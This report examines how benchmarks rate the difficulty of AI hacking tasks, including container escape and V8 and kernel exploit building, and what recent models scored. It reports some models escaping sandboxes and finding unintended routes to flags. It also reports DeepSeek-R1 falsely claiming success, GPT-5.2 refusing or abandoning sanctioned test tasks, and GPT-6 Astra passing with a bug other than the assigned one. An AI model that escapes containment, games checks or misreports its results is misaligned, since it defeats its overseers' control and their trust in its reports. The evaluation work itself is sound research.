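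### Checking SOLVE against a contest

Irregular used SOLVE to score 16 challenges, ranging from beginner to hard, from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared the scores with the contest results using R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for.

| Contest measure | R² with the SOLVE score |
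|---|---|
| Difficulty label from the challenge's authors | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved it (logarithm) | 0.83 |
| First solve time (logarithm) | 0.72 |

The R² between the number of teams and the first solve time was 0.88. Irregular doesn't expect any rating to do better than that.

These are good results for a score that requires no contest, but 16 challenges are a small sample. Even if Irregular had picked them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the R² of 0.72 would run from about 0.37 to 0.90. The wide range of difficulty also tends to raise R². Most people in the field could tell a beginners' exercise from a hard problem, and a scale that does this well may still order the hard problems poorly. The contest data are also weakest for the hard problems, because few teams solved them. One of the 16 went unsolved, so Irregular set its first solve time to 48 hours, the length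 of the contest.

Irregular scored the challenges after the contest had ended, and the contest's organisers regularly publish statistics. A judge who knew which challenges most teams had failed to solve might have given those challenges higher difficulty scores, and Irregular mentions no precaution against this.

The comparison also didn't test whether SOLVE can compare tasks from different sources, one of the main reasons for having it, because all 16 challenges came from one contest. Within that contest, Irregular considers SOLVE comparable to the authors' labels, with the added benefit that its four component scores show where the difficulty lies.

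Irregular lists many other limits of SOLVE. Judges partly score a task by comparing it with others they know, and different experts may give the same task different scores. Some formulas need adjusting, since code that is very hard to decipher barely raises the code analysis score. Version 0.5 covers only tasks in which the solver has the code and must find and exploit a flaw. For the reverse-engineering challenges in the comparison, the judges skipped vulnerability discovery and gave it a zero, which sometimes produced odd scores. At least three of the 16 challenges were clear outliers. Irregular also wants much more comparison with how people of different backgrounds perform before anyone relies on SOLVE as a predictor.

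Anthropic nevertheless used SOLVE in measuring how well Claude Opus 4.5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities, according to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives results for the company's own tasks, which Irregular rates easy, medium or hard. The leading models solved almost none of the hard tasks until mid-2025, but about 60% of them by late autumn. The ratings make this more informative than a bare percentage, because Irregular built the hard tasks to require advanced or expert skills. But the models' supporting software also changed between measurements, so the models alone may not account for the whole increase. Irregular keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

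### Scoring attacks with many steps

A real intrusion usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker may also have to study the target, deceive an employee, avoid detection and move from one machine to another. Irregular extended its system to such attacks in 2026 with SOLVE+, which adds reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering (manipulating people) and planning to vulnerability research and exploit development.

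The evaluation's authors divide the attack into steps and score it before any AI attempts it, so the models' results can't influence the ratings. They score each step on every capability except planning, using written descriptions of each level. On the scale for the breadth of reconnaissance, for example, 0 means that the testers supply all the information about the target, and 10 means that the target actively works against reconnaissance. A formula combines the capability scores for the step:

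Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the capability scores and n is 5. A capability the step doesn't require scores 0 and adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum. Subtracting n − 1 cancels these additions when a step requires only one capability, so the step gets exactly that capability's score. The exponentials make the highest score dominate. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security comes to 3.2, and even two scores of 3.0 come to only 3.7.

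The same formula combines the step scores, s₁ to sₙ, where n is now the number of steps. The authors score planning once for the whole attack, and it can add at most two points:

SOLVE+ = planning / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step attack modelled on APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, so according to the bands a newcomer could do any single step. The other nine steps together added a little over one point, and planning, which scored 4.2, added 0.84. This brought the whole attack to 5.4, which is in the medium band.

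Ten easy steps are plausibly harder than one, but the post doesn't compare any SOLVE+ score with human attempts. How much harder depends on the formula, which treats each additional point as multiplying the difficulty by about 2.7. Irregular calls the total coarse and reports the step scores with it. The step scores are more useful for judging a model, because they show which step the model failed and which capability that step required.

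Irregular also suggests using the scores to estimate how much a model helps its user. It reasons that a model that completes an expert-level step gives expert-level ability to whoever operates it. This holds only if the rating is accurate for people and the model performs as well on the user's real target as it did in the test.

### How experts rated SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container-escape tasks from the University of Oxford and AISI, rates difficulty on a simpler scale from 1 to 5. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and the agent has to escape the container and read a flag stored on the virtual machine. An agent that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine, which protects the real computer. The agent knows that escape is the goal but normally isn't told which weakness to use. Nobody monitors it, so it doesn't need to be stealthy.

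One expert rated the tasks by estimating how long a security professional would need to solve them. Marchand and colleagues assume that this professional already knows about container escapes, can look up reference material online, and takes a fairly direct path to the solution. Someone who spent an afternoon on a wrong idea would exceed most of the estimates.

The difficulty levels can't be converted directly into hours. Level 5 tasks are estimated to take one to two hours, but so are three of the seven level 3 tasks, and both level 4 tasks have shorter estimates. The rating guide also mentions the kind of work involved, such as adapting existing code at level 3 and a deep understanding of the system at level 5.

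Two other experts rated the tasks with the same guide, without seeing the first expert's ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.816. No two experts differed by more than two levels on any task.

Most of the exact agreement was on the easy tasks. All three experts gave the same rating to five of the six tasks at levels 1 and 2, but to only two of the 12 at levels 3 to 5. They rated the task built on CVE-2022-0811 at 5, 4 and 3. The alpha is probably high largely because the experts could tell easy tasks from hard ones, and it is weaker evidence for the order of the hard ones.

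Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the ratings are right. The experts used the same guide and probably had similar experience, so they could all make the same mistake. If all three underestimated how long it takes to get an exploit working on an unfamiliar system, they would still agree with one another. Checking the ratings would require timing professionals on the tasks, and Marchand and colleagues don't report any such timings. For SOLVE, Irregular did compare scores with the performance of real contestants, but it reports no measure of agreement between judges.

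### What the models achieved

The first results were broadly consistent with the ratings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every attempt at levels 1 and 2 and in 40% of attempts at level 3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 67% of attempts at level 1, 40% at level 2, and none at higher levels. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks.

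AISI published that account on March 23, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The table gives average success rates over the five attempts. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while the three newer models had 100 million.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
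|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30–60 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 0% | 33% | 47% | 87% |

The early zeros come from the paper's main text, but its detailed results list two successes for Opus 4.5 at level 5, both on the same task. The paper does not explain the difference.

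Marchand and colleagues say that Mythos saturated the benchmark. This is clearly true by pass@5, on which Mythos scores 100%, but it scores 67% on the stricter pass^5 because it succeeded in all five attempts on only 12 of the 18 tasks. Its average success rate was 84%. The benchmark has no tasks left that Mythos can't do, but it can still measure how reliably a model escapes.

The paper compares the 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once. The model's average success rate was about half. The paper also notes that the best scores on Cybench took roughly 18 months to rise from 10% to 82%. This comparison makes progress on SandboxEscapeBench look faster than it was, because the best early models were already halfway to the maximum.

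The later models also had 40 times as many tokens. In the original runs, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 might have done better with 100 million tokens. But the budget can't explain why Mythos did so much better than Opus 4.6 at level 5, since it was the same for both.

The ratings did not predict the order of difficulty at the top of the scale. All three newer models in the table did better at level 5 than at level 4, and so did GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 47% at level 5 and 0% at level 4. The other two experts' ratings wouldn't have helped, since one rated both level 4 tasks at 3 and the other rated them at 3 and 4. But level 4 has only two tasks, so one unusual task can distort the result.

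The time estimates were also unreliable within level 3. GPT-5 succeeded in nine of ten attempts on two tasks that the expert estimated at one to two hours, but failed all five attempts on a task estimated at about 30 minutes. The ratings therefore support the claim that early models could do the easy tasks and struggled with the rest, but they are too unreliable to place a model precisely between levels 3 and 5.

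Tasks with low difficulty ratings can still be important. Levels 1 and 2 include configuration mistakes that are common in developers' tools and hastily built agent prototypes. For a company that runs AI agents in containers, the early models' perfect scores on these tasks may have mattered more than their failures on the harder ones.

### Refusals, early exits and crashes

An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's difficulty. Marchand and colleagues looked for such failures by searching the transcripts for certain patterns and having a language model read some of the transcripts.

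GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. The paper suggests that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response, and it used refusal-like language in about 46% of its attempts, often asking for authorisation before continuing. In about 92% of the failures the researchers examined, it stopped before using up its token budget. They attribute a large fraction of the affected GPT models' failures to such refusals. GPT-5.2's score of zero at level 3 is therefore weak evidence that those tasks were too hard for it. An attacker who found a way around the refusals might have got much better results from the model.

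Claude Opus 4.5 never gave up early in the failures the researchers examined, so its failures are better evidence of a real limit. However, that limit may have been the token budget.

DeepSeek-R1 often reported success when it had failed, submitting an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt. The grader accepts only the exact flag, so this didn't raise its score, but an evaluator who trusted its reports would have greatly overrated it. Models also found four unintended routes to the flag during development, and passes by those routes would have been little evidence of how they handled the rated difficulty.

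In the longer runs, models sometimes broke the container or the virtual machine while trying an exploit and could not continue. Such crashes occurred in all 14 of Mythos's failures, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. They make it hard to tell how much a larger budget helps. Success on the harder tasks levelled off at high budgets, but Marchand and colleagues think this was largely because of the crashes.

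They count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. This is reasonable for estimating the danger from a single attempt, but it makes the tasks look harder for Mythos than they were. Mythos escaped in all 76 attempts that did not end in a crash. Half of its crashes came in its ten attempts at level 4, so the low score there may reflect fragile test environments more than the difficulty of escaping. But ignoring the crashes would be too generous, since a more careful attacker might have avoided some of them.

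GPT-5.5 used refusal-like language in about 36% of its attempts, but mostly after the environment had broken and it could no longer make progress. An evaluator who counted only refusals might have attributed those failures to the model's safety training.

### Why the top level left no room

A difficulty rating of 5 out of 5 means only that a task is among the hardest in SandboxEscapeBench. Experts estimated that a professional would need one to two hours for each of these tasks. AISI's narrow suite has tasks of up to 12 hours, and the median exploit in the RAND study took 22 days. Once a model can do all the two-hour tasks, SandboxEscapeBench can't show whether it could also do tasks that take a day or a month.

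The times are short because every task Marchand and colleagues chose uses a documented type of weakness with a known exploit, so a professional can look up earlier work instead of discovering a new weakness. Choosing tasks this way gave them a fixed set of problems with solutions they could verify. AISI says it limited the public release to known types of vulnerability partly for security reasons, and it keeps a separate set of tasks private.

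Mythos's result therefore supports only the claim that, with a large token budget and no one monitoring it, the model could usually escape from containers with documented weaknesses, using exploits that would take a professional an estimated two hours at most. The benchmark doesn't test escapes from virtual machines, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating its scores as the likelihood of a break-in at a well-defended company.

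Adding harder tasks would help, but perhaps not for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to challenge models for years saturate within months. When Irregular wrote *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, some models had mostly saturated even its hard tasks, although none had solved its multi-step scenarios.

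Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a newer suite, FrontierCyber, in which models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. This removes the two-hour ceiling, because some of these products may be extremely hard to break into. But a SOLVE judge has to know the solution, so nobody can rate a FrontierCyber task until someone has solved it.

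## Triggering a known bug and building a working exploit

A professional might need an hour to crash a program using a bug, but weeks to take control of the program using the same bug. A claim that a model "solved a known CVE" often leaves out which goal the testers set.

### From reaching the code to controlling the program

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to show how far an agent gets from reaching the faulty code towards controlling the program. For each of the 41 V8 bugs, an agent can earn up to 16 separately graded capabilities in five tiers. Some are what exploit developers call primitives, which are dependable abilities, such as reading a chosen piece of memory, that an attacker gains from a bug and builds on. Each model had three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns in each run. A turn is one round of thinking and one tool call. The table counts a bug in a row if the model earned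 at least one of that row's capabilities in any of the three runs.

| Tier | What the agent has shown | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Coverage | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4. Triggering | Its input makes the vulnerable version fail in a way the fixed version doesn't | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
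| 3. Engine-specific primitives | It has some control over memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| 2. General-purpose primitives | It can learn about or control memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Control-flow hijack | It can redirect what the program does next | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Code execution | It runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row provides almost no evidence of skill, because the agents had the patch, which shows where the faulty code is. Counting a crash as success would make GPT-5.5 look fairly close to Mythos, with 27 bugs to 37, but Mythos achieved code execution on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none.

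A test that stops at the crash also leaves out most of the work of building an exploit. In its successful runs, Mythos had its first engine-specific primitives within about 40 turns but needed between 110 and 200 to reach code execution.

Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models stalled because of limits in their reasoning, not a lack of turns, since many stalled runs ended well before turn 300. This is suggestive, but a run can also end early because the model gave up. When the test software reminded models to keep going and to submit what they had, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs broke off with technical errors, and Mythos reached code execution on 16 bugs instead of 18. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines both sets of Mythos runs and reports code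 execution on 21 bugs. All three Mythos figures are correct, but they cover different runs.

### Three benchmarks and what they accept

ExploitBench is the smallest of three benchmarks that evaluators often cite for work on known bugs. The benchmarks differ in what the agent is given at the start and what it must achieve.

| | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,507 | 898 | 41 |
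| Software | Open-source programs, mostly in C and C++ | Similar programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | V8 |
| Given to the agent | Description and source code | Description, source code and an input that triggers the bug | Description, source code and the patch |
| Success | Triggering the bug | Unauthorised code execution through that bug | Up to 16 capabilities |
| Grader | Runs the input on the vulnerable and fixed versions | Flag check, then an AI judge | Automatic checks |
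| Defences | Not part of the test | Off by default | On |
| Limit in the original tests | 100 steps | 2 hours | 300 turns |

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. The agent reads a short description of a bug and searches the code for an input that triggers it. The median codebase has about 390,000 lines. The testers then run the agent's input on the program as it was before and after the bug was fixed. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. The agent passes if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't.

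Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. This is only a rough estimate of human time for CyberGym, since those experts worked on other vulnerabilities, but they had the same kind of goal.

On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the bugs from the source code alone and about 9% when it also had a description of the bug. Its success rate rose well beyond that when the testers added a record of the crash, and rose again when they added the patch. Someone who quotes a CyberGym score without saying what information the model had could therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

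The best CyberGym scores in 2025 were 17.9% and, on a sample of 300 tasks, 22.0% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for security work, scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. CyberGym is therefore close to saturation. The same article gives ExploitGym scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and just under 26% for GPT-5.5. The gap between these two models is about four percentage points on CyberGym but more than thirteen on ExploitGym, where the agent has to build an exploit.

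*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from an overlapping team, covers more of a defender's job. It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects to test whether agents can find a vulnerability, trigger it and write a patch, but it still doesn't require an exploit.

### The same kind of bug with a harder goal

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, picks up roughly where CyberGym stops. The agent gets an input that already triggers the bug and has to turn it into a working exploit. A flag is stored where only code with forbidden privileges can read it. Of the 898 tasks, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

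Most of ExploitGym's 520 tasks in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, which allows a fairly direct comparison between triggering a bug and exploiting it. ExploitGym rebuilt these programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped them at the first memory error, before an exploit could go further. GPT-5.5 triggered about 82% of the bugs in CyberGym but exploited only 71 of the 520 (14%) in ExploitGym, even though it no longer had to find the triggering input.

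Some of that gap doesn't reflect skill. The two sets of bugs overlap only partly, ExploitGym had a two-hour limit, and some of its bugs may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues solved 239 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks across all their runs, but they don't have a reference exploit for every task, so nobody knows how many of the rest can be solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
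|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

Mythos solved 21% of the tasks on both V8 and ordinary programs, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had slightly higher success rates on V8. The paper describes V8 as substantially harder, but although the models solved fewer V8 tasks in total, there were also fewer to attempt. The kernel looks harder than either, with success rates of 6% for Mythos and 11% for GPT-5.5.

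The time limit also limited the best model's score. In a separate run with six hours per task, Mythos had solved 127 tasks after two hours and 204 by the end, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved only one more after the first two hours. Mythos had solved 157 tasks by the two-hour point in the main run, so differences of a few dozen tasks between single runs may not mean much.

Other failures came from models giving up early or refusing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, often because it concluded early that a bug was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. The testers had switched off the safety filters that normally surround these models. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, so its 120 successes measure the model's capability without filters rather than what an ordinary customer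 could get from it.

### What happens when the defences are on

The main ExploitGym results come from programs with their standard defences switched off. These defences include randomised memory layouts, which stop an attacker from predicting where code and data are, and V8's heap sandbox. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and reran every task that a model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
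|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Mythos kept 45 of its 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 kept 21 of its 120. The other four models kept none of their combined 38. The bugs, descriptions, triggering inputs and any published severity scores were the same as before.

The defences probably account for most of this drop, but some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. On the ExploitBench bugs where Mythos reached code execution at all, it typically did so in two runs out of three. Mythos lost 71% of its ExploitGym successes, far more than that one-in-three failure rate would suggest. The re-run also has a bias in the other direction, because it skipped tasks that a model had failed with the defences off, and a second attempt might have solved a few of those.

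Defences reduce success by different amounts for different models. In V8, Mythos kept 45% of its successes when defences were turned on, while GPT-5.5 kept 11%. A test builder therefore couldn't measure difficulty with defences off and then apply a standard correction for a protected system, because a correction that fits one model would be badly wrong for another.

The choice of bugs can affect a model's score more than the defences do. Mythos reached code execution on 44% of the bugs in ExploitBench with every V8 defence on, but solved only 21% of ExploitGym's V8 tasks with the defences off. ExploitBench's bugs came from a public tracker of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym includes many crashes that were found by automated testing and may not be exploitable. Within ExploitGym, models did better on V8 bugs reported by people than on those from automated testing. ExploitBench was also easier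 in other ways: the agent had the patch, and the score pooled three runs, where ExploitGym allowed one. A reader therefore can't assume that a test with defences on is harder without knowing how the testers chose the bugs.

### Checking which bug the agent used

An agent that submits ExploitGym's flag has run code that it shouldn't have been able to run, but it may have done so without exploiting the assigned bug. Mythos captured 226 flags, 69 of them without exploiting that bug, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 90 without exploiting it. GPT-5.5 was therefore only 7% behind Mythos in flags captured, but 24% behind in exploits of the assigned bug.

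The flag count includes exploits of bugs other than the assigned one. This makes it the worse number for calibration, though arguably the better one for someone worried about attacks, since an attacker can use whichever bug works. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the assigned bug was a dead end and searched for something new.

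A simple program can check a flag but can't easily tell which bug the agent used to get it, so ExploitGym uses AI agents as judges. A judge reads the exploit and the record of the attempt, then decides whether the agent used the assigned bug. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 successful attempts. The judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. The one running on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and, in the other two, wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug. In the main tests, the two judges disagreed on 19 of 313 cases, which people then decided.

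Anthropic, however, ran the tests of Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 and used only the Claude judge, so Mythos's count of 157 successes may be slightly too high. The experts had marked 28 of the 58 attempts as exploits of an unrelated bug, and the judge wrongly accepted two of those. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be mistakes, which is too few to change the comparison with GPT-5.5. The sample is small, so the true error rate could be much higher or lower.

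Lee and Brumley reject AI judges, which they say introduce bias and grade inconsistently. ExploitBench uses automatic checks with secret values that change each time, so an agent can't pass by printing the right answer or claiming to have succeeded. The agent must pass three rounds with different memory layouts. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, which fail when the layout changes, and none earned credit that way.

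The three rounds also require more reliability than ExploitGym, where the agent can reset the target and try again, and one captured flag is enough. ExploitBench's standard is therefore somewhat closer to that of the buyers in the RAND study. But ExploitBench still tests one known version of V8, and an attacker often can't be sure which version a victim is running.

Automatic checks can also pass an exploit that uses a different bug from the one assigned, which ExploitGym's judges are meant to catch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an ExploitBench task on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled a different known bug and reached code execution through that one. A check for code execution would accept this result. Lee and Brumley wrote that their checks were aligned with the intended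 task by design, but this case shows that the claim is too strong.

CyberGym's grader can tie a pass to a particular bug without an AI judge, because it doesn't count a crash that also occurs in the fixed version. But this method depends on the fix being complete. Wang and colleagues found 18 bugs that the official patch hadn't fully fixed, so an agent could trigger one correctly and still fail because the patched program also crashed. They replaced those patched versions with later ones. Other inputs crashed the fixed program because of a different bug, occasionally a previously unreported one.

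An automatic check gives stronger evidence than a transcript review that the agent gained a capability. But a person or a model has to read the transcript to establish how the agent gained it, at least until automatic checks can distinguish one bug from another at the highest capability levels.

### When the type of bug stops predicting success

On ExploitBench, the kind of bug and its location predicted difficulty quite well for the weaker models. These models got furthest on type-confusion bugs in the part of V8 that runs WebAssembly, a compact program format for browsers. In these bugs, the program mistakes one kind of data for another. The models got no primitives from bugs in V8's just-in-time compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while it runs. Lee and Brumley suggest that the WebAssembly bugs are easier to follow because the relevant code is in one place, whereas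 a compiler bug may depend on several stages of translation and on their timing.

The type of bug largely stopped mattering for Mythos. Its 18 successes were six WebAssembly bugs, three from the compiler group and nine from a group of historical bugs. These counts are limited evidence because half of the successes are in a group that isn't defined by type, and the counts don't give the success rate for each type. But three compiler bugs is a clear change from none, and Mythos still failed on 23 bugs, so the pattern didn't disappear simply because the model solved everything.

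In CyberGym, the length of the input needed to trigger a bug was a similar predictor. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only about 10% of the bugs whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and these bugs make up 65.7% of the benchmark. Assuming the score covers the full benchmark, a model that scores 85.6% overall must have solved at least 78% of the long-input bugs, even if it solved every other task. Input length would have seemed a sensible way to label tasks as hard in 2025, but a year later it would have been little help in predicting whether the best models could solve them.

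Which bugs are hard can also differ between two strong models. In ExploitGym, Mythos and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, but GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos did not, and it did nearly twice as well as Mythos on the kernel. Chance explains part of this, because each model had one attempt per task. The kernel result is less likely to be due to chance, and no single ranking of the tasks by difficulty would fit both models well.

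Specialists' expectations have failed in the same way. For one V8 bug, Lee had discussed a possible approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos used this approach to build an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the public ones had depended on luck. An expert would presumably have given a reliable exploit for that bug a very high difficulty score.

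Evidence for a fixed difficulty anchor from one generation of models therefore doesn't carry over to the next. The anchor may still be accurate for people, but evaluators who use it to predict which tasks a new model will fail have to test that prediction again on the new model.

### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the latest results for the two exploitation benchmarks, from September 2026. OpenAI ran its own models without their production safeguards.

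| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

The ExploitGym score corresponds to about 380 solved tasks. If OpenAI used the standard settings, at least 140 of these are tasks that no model solved in the original tests, so many of those early failures came from the models' limits rather than from bugs that were impossible to exploit.

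Scores from different test runs may not be directly comparable. OpenAI removed ExploitGym's time limit for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, although it says this made little difference. Neowin reports a score of nearly 26% for GPT-5.5, about twice the 13% in the original paper. A longer time limit might explain the gap, since OpenAI mentions a six-hour limit and the paper used two hours, but Neowin doesn't say.

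Epoch AI explains that the public ExploitBench leaderboard shows the average fraction of the 16 capabilities that a model earns, not the share of bugs on which it reached code execution. Nine of the 16 belong to the three lowest tiers, so a model could score 56% without ever getting out of V8's sandbox. According to Socket, OpenAI's score also pools capabilities from five attempts at each bug, which gives a higher result than averaging the attempts would. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 78.5% therefore doesn't show that it was almost twice as good as Mythos Preview, which reached code execution on 44% of bugs.

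Astra saturated ExploitBench with a perfect score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a newer version with 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026 because of concerns about contamination. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer limits.

The fall from 100% to 39.0% can't be attributed to contamination alone, because the goal also changed. The newer test measures how often the agent achieves code execution, both in V8 and in official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 bugs may not allow it. On the original ladder, an agent that gained every capability except code execution would earn 15 of the 16 points for a bug, but the same attempt would count as a failure on the newer test.

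## What public exploit code does to test results

OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench partly because its models might have learned about the old bugs in training. Most hacking benchmarks carry this risk because their tasks come from finished contests or disclosed vulnerabilities, and people have often published solutions to both. A model can therefore pass by doing hours of original work, or by remembering or finding someone else's solution.

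### How public material changes the task

If a model's training data included a working exploit for a CVE, the model may only have to recall the code and adapt it to the test machine. Suppose a professional needs eight hours to write the exploit from scratch but one hour to adapt a published version. A model that adapts the published version has done the one-hour task, but an evaluator who uses the from-scratch time will credit it with an eight-hour task.

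Write-ups and patches in the training data usually reveal less than exploit code does. A patch shows which lines were faulty, and a write-up explains how somebody attacked them. A model that has learned from them may not need to find the flaw, but it still has to write the exploit. If it can skip finding the flaw, the human time overstates the difficulty of the model's task by however long people spent on that step.

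An agent with internet access can also look up code and write-ups during the test. This is easier to account for, because the searches appear in the transcript and testers can give human experts the same access. SandboxEscapeBench's time estimates already assume that experts have it. First solve times are less suitable for comparison with an agent that can search, because they come from contests in which nobody had yet published a solution.

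An agent that copies a published solution to the benchmark, such as a flag, from its training data or a website has done none of the work that the anchor measures. CyberGym is exposed to this because 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks come from ARVO, a public dataset that includes an input triggering each bug. A model is probably less likely to memorise such an input than a readable article, particularly if the input is a long binary file, but an agent with internet access could download it.

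### Giving the agent a proof of concept

Testers rarely know what a model read in training, but they can give it a proof of concept and measure how its results change. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks built from 40 CVEs in the Linux and Windows kernels. The agent has to build an exploit primitive, such as the ability to write a chosen value to a chosen memory address. It always receives a description of the flaw and the patch, and in one of the two conditions it also receives a reference proof of concept.

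| Model and agent software | Solved without proof of concept | Solved with proof of concept |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 combinations | 37 of 495 (7.5%) | 113 of 495 (22.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 15 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 6 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The proof of concept tripled the overall success rate, but it didn't help Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. An evaluator therefore can't correct for public code by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score.

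Public exploit code also changed which tasks looked hard. Six of the 25 Linux tasks were not solved by any combination without the code, but at least one combination solved most of the six when given it. A benchmark that ranked tasks by success without the code would have put all six in its hardest category, including those an agent could solve with it.

Adapting the code was still difficult, since 77% of attempts failed even with the proof of concept. The agents often crashed the kernel but couldn't turn the crash into the required primitive. Knowing about a public proof of concept is therefore much less useful to a model than knowing a complete solution.

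The difference between the two conditions doesn't measure how much contamination inflates an ordinary score. A model may remember public code even when the testers withhold it, which would make the difference too small. But a vague memory is presumably less useful than a file the agent can open and run. The smaller differences between models are also uncertain, because each combination had only one attempt per task. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times with the proofs of concept, it solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks.

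### Bugs from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. The model can't have memorised an exploit for a bug that became public later, so a lower success rate on later bugs may be a sign of contamination. Wang and colleagues compared four models' success rates on CyberGym bugs that became public before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Bugs disclosed before the cutoff | Bugs disclosed after the cutoff |
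|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
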